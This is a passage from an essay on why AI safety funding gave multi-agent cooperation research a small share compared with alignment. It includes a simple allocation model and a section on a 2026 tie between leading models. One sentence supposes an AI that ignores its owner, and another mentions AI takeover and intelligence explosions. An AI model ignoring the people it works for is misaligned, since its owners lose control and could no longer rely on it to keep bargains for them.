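Some influential early work did assume a single dominant AI. Yudkowsky's 2004 plan began with one, and Bostrom gave multipolar outcomes little space in *Superintelligence*. It is harder to show that this assumption caused the small share. If it had, we would expect people who rejected it to have worked on problems other than alignment. Hanson did, but Christiano expected many superintelligent systems and still chose alignment. Christiano may not have been typical, though, since he told the critic that he probably agreed with more of the post than most alignment researchers would. The assumption also doesn't explain why machine learning researchers preferred games of pure conflict, since most of them were not planning for an all-powerful AI. They may have chosen these games because the two-player versions are unusually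 easy to analyse.

One rival explanation, that researchers had few multi-agent systems to study, accounts for only some of the missing research. Hammond and colleagues note that such systems are still rare, and that developers often confine them to controlled places such as automated warehouses. This helps explain why experiments on cooperation between language models came late. It cannot explain why so few people worked on proofs about programs or models of races, because neither requires a working AI. People also wrote about superintelligence without having a superintelligent system to study.

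The field also had trouble recruiting people without technical training, which Farquhar suspected had held back spending on AI strategy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that social scientists, apart from some economists and a few others, had been slow to pay attention to AI. This probably explains much of why so few people studied treaties and races between states, but little of the shortage of research on bargaining between programs. That research needed mathematicians and computer scientists, whom the field was already hiring.

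The best explanation for the lack of attention in technical research is probably the belief that alignment comes first, whether there is one AI system or many. An AI that ignores its owner cannot keep a bargain on the owner's behalf, and cooperation among many systems is harder to study than the behaviour of one. Hammond and colleagues give the unsolved problems of single agents as another reason.

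Critch agreed that alignment was a good first step but thought the argument had a bad precedent. Many AI researchers had described improving capabilities as a step towards making AI safe and useful, and safety research had then fallen behind. Starting with alignment also makes sense only if there is enough time left for cooperation. Suppose alignment takes 15 years of research, cooperation takes 10, and powerful AI arrives in 20. Researchers could finish in time by working on both at once, but would finish five years late if they started on cooperation only after solving alignment. The two subjects also need partly different skills, so adding game theorists need not take anyone away from alignment.

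These explanations can all be true, and the surviving records don't show how much each contributed. Budgets, for instance, rarely show what donors would have funded if more people had applied.

### When a small share is neglect

Giving 5 percent of a budget to a problem is neglect only if the problem deserved more. Whether it did depends on how likely a multipolar outcome was and how much research could improve it. A commenter on the 2017 post asked for a rough calculation. The critic declined, saying the values were too ill-defined and the question came down to how likely and how neglected the multi-agent scenarios were. That answer did not address whether research would have helped.

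A simple model includes that factor. Suppose alignment research is useful in every future, while research on cooperation is useful only in a multipolar one, which has probability P. Suppose also that each doubling of spending on either subject does a fixed amount of good. Let t be the good that a doubling does for cooperation in a multipolar world, divided by the good it does for alignment. The best share for cooperation is then

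Pt / (1 + Pt).

| Chance of a multipolar outcome | Cooperation research a tenth as useful | Half as useful | Equally useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 20% | 33% |
| 90% | 8% | 31% | 47% |

Two people could accept the same budget figures and disagree about whether the field had neglected cooperation research, because they differed on how useful it was. Someone who gave a multipolar outcome even odds and thought cooperation research a tenth as useful as alignment research would have wanted to spend about 5 percent of the budget on it, close to the low estimate for 2016. Someone who gave the same odds but thought the two equally useful would have wanted to spend 33 percent, more than even the high estimate.

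The model leaves out considerations on both sides. Economists and computer scientists outside AI safety had studied negotiation, auctions and software agents for decades, so a safety donor's money might have added little. But if that research did not suit very powerful systems, the need for new work was greater. Someone who thought a multipolar world was likely but almost impossible to manage might also have preferred to fund efforts to avoid it. The lack of research would then be deliberate, but it would still leave people poorly prepared if those efforts failed.

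### A tie at the top in 2026

The AI market now looks more multipolar than the early picture of a single winner suggested. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic and OpenAI had also shared first place a month earlier, with a Google model close behind (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The exact order depends on the measure, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2.

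The tie is evidence against the idea that the first company to build a very capable model would quickly leave everyone else behind. It is weaker evidence about what happens next. The scores cover only models that companies have let others test, and neither model is close to being able to take over. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees. A lead of a few weeks matters little at the current pace of progress but could become decisive in a fast enough intelligence explosion. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so the US government could in principle take control of both.

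A donor who considers cooperation research half as useful as alignment research, and who now gives a multipolar outcome a 90 percent chance instead of 50, should raise cooperation research's share of its funding from 20 to 31 percent. Donors in 2016 could not have known about the tie, so it doesn't show that they chose badly. But they could have read Hanson and Christiano, who had already given reasons to expect that no single project would pull far ahead.
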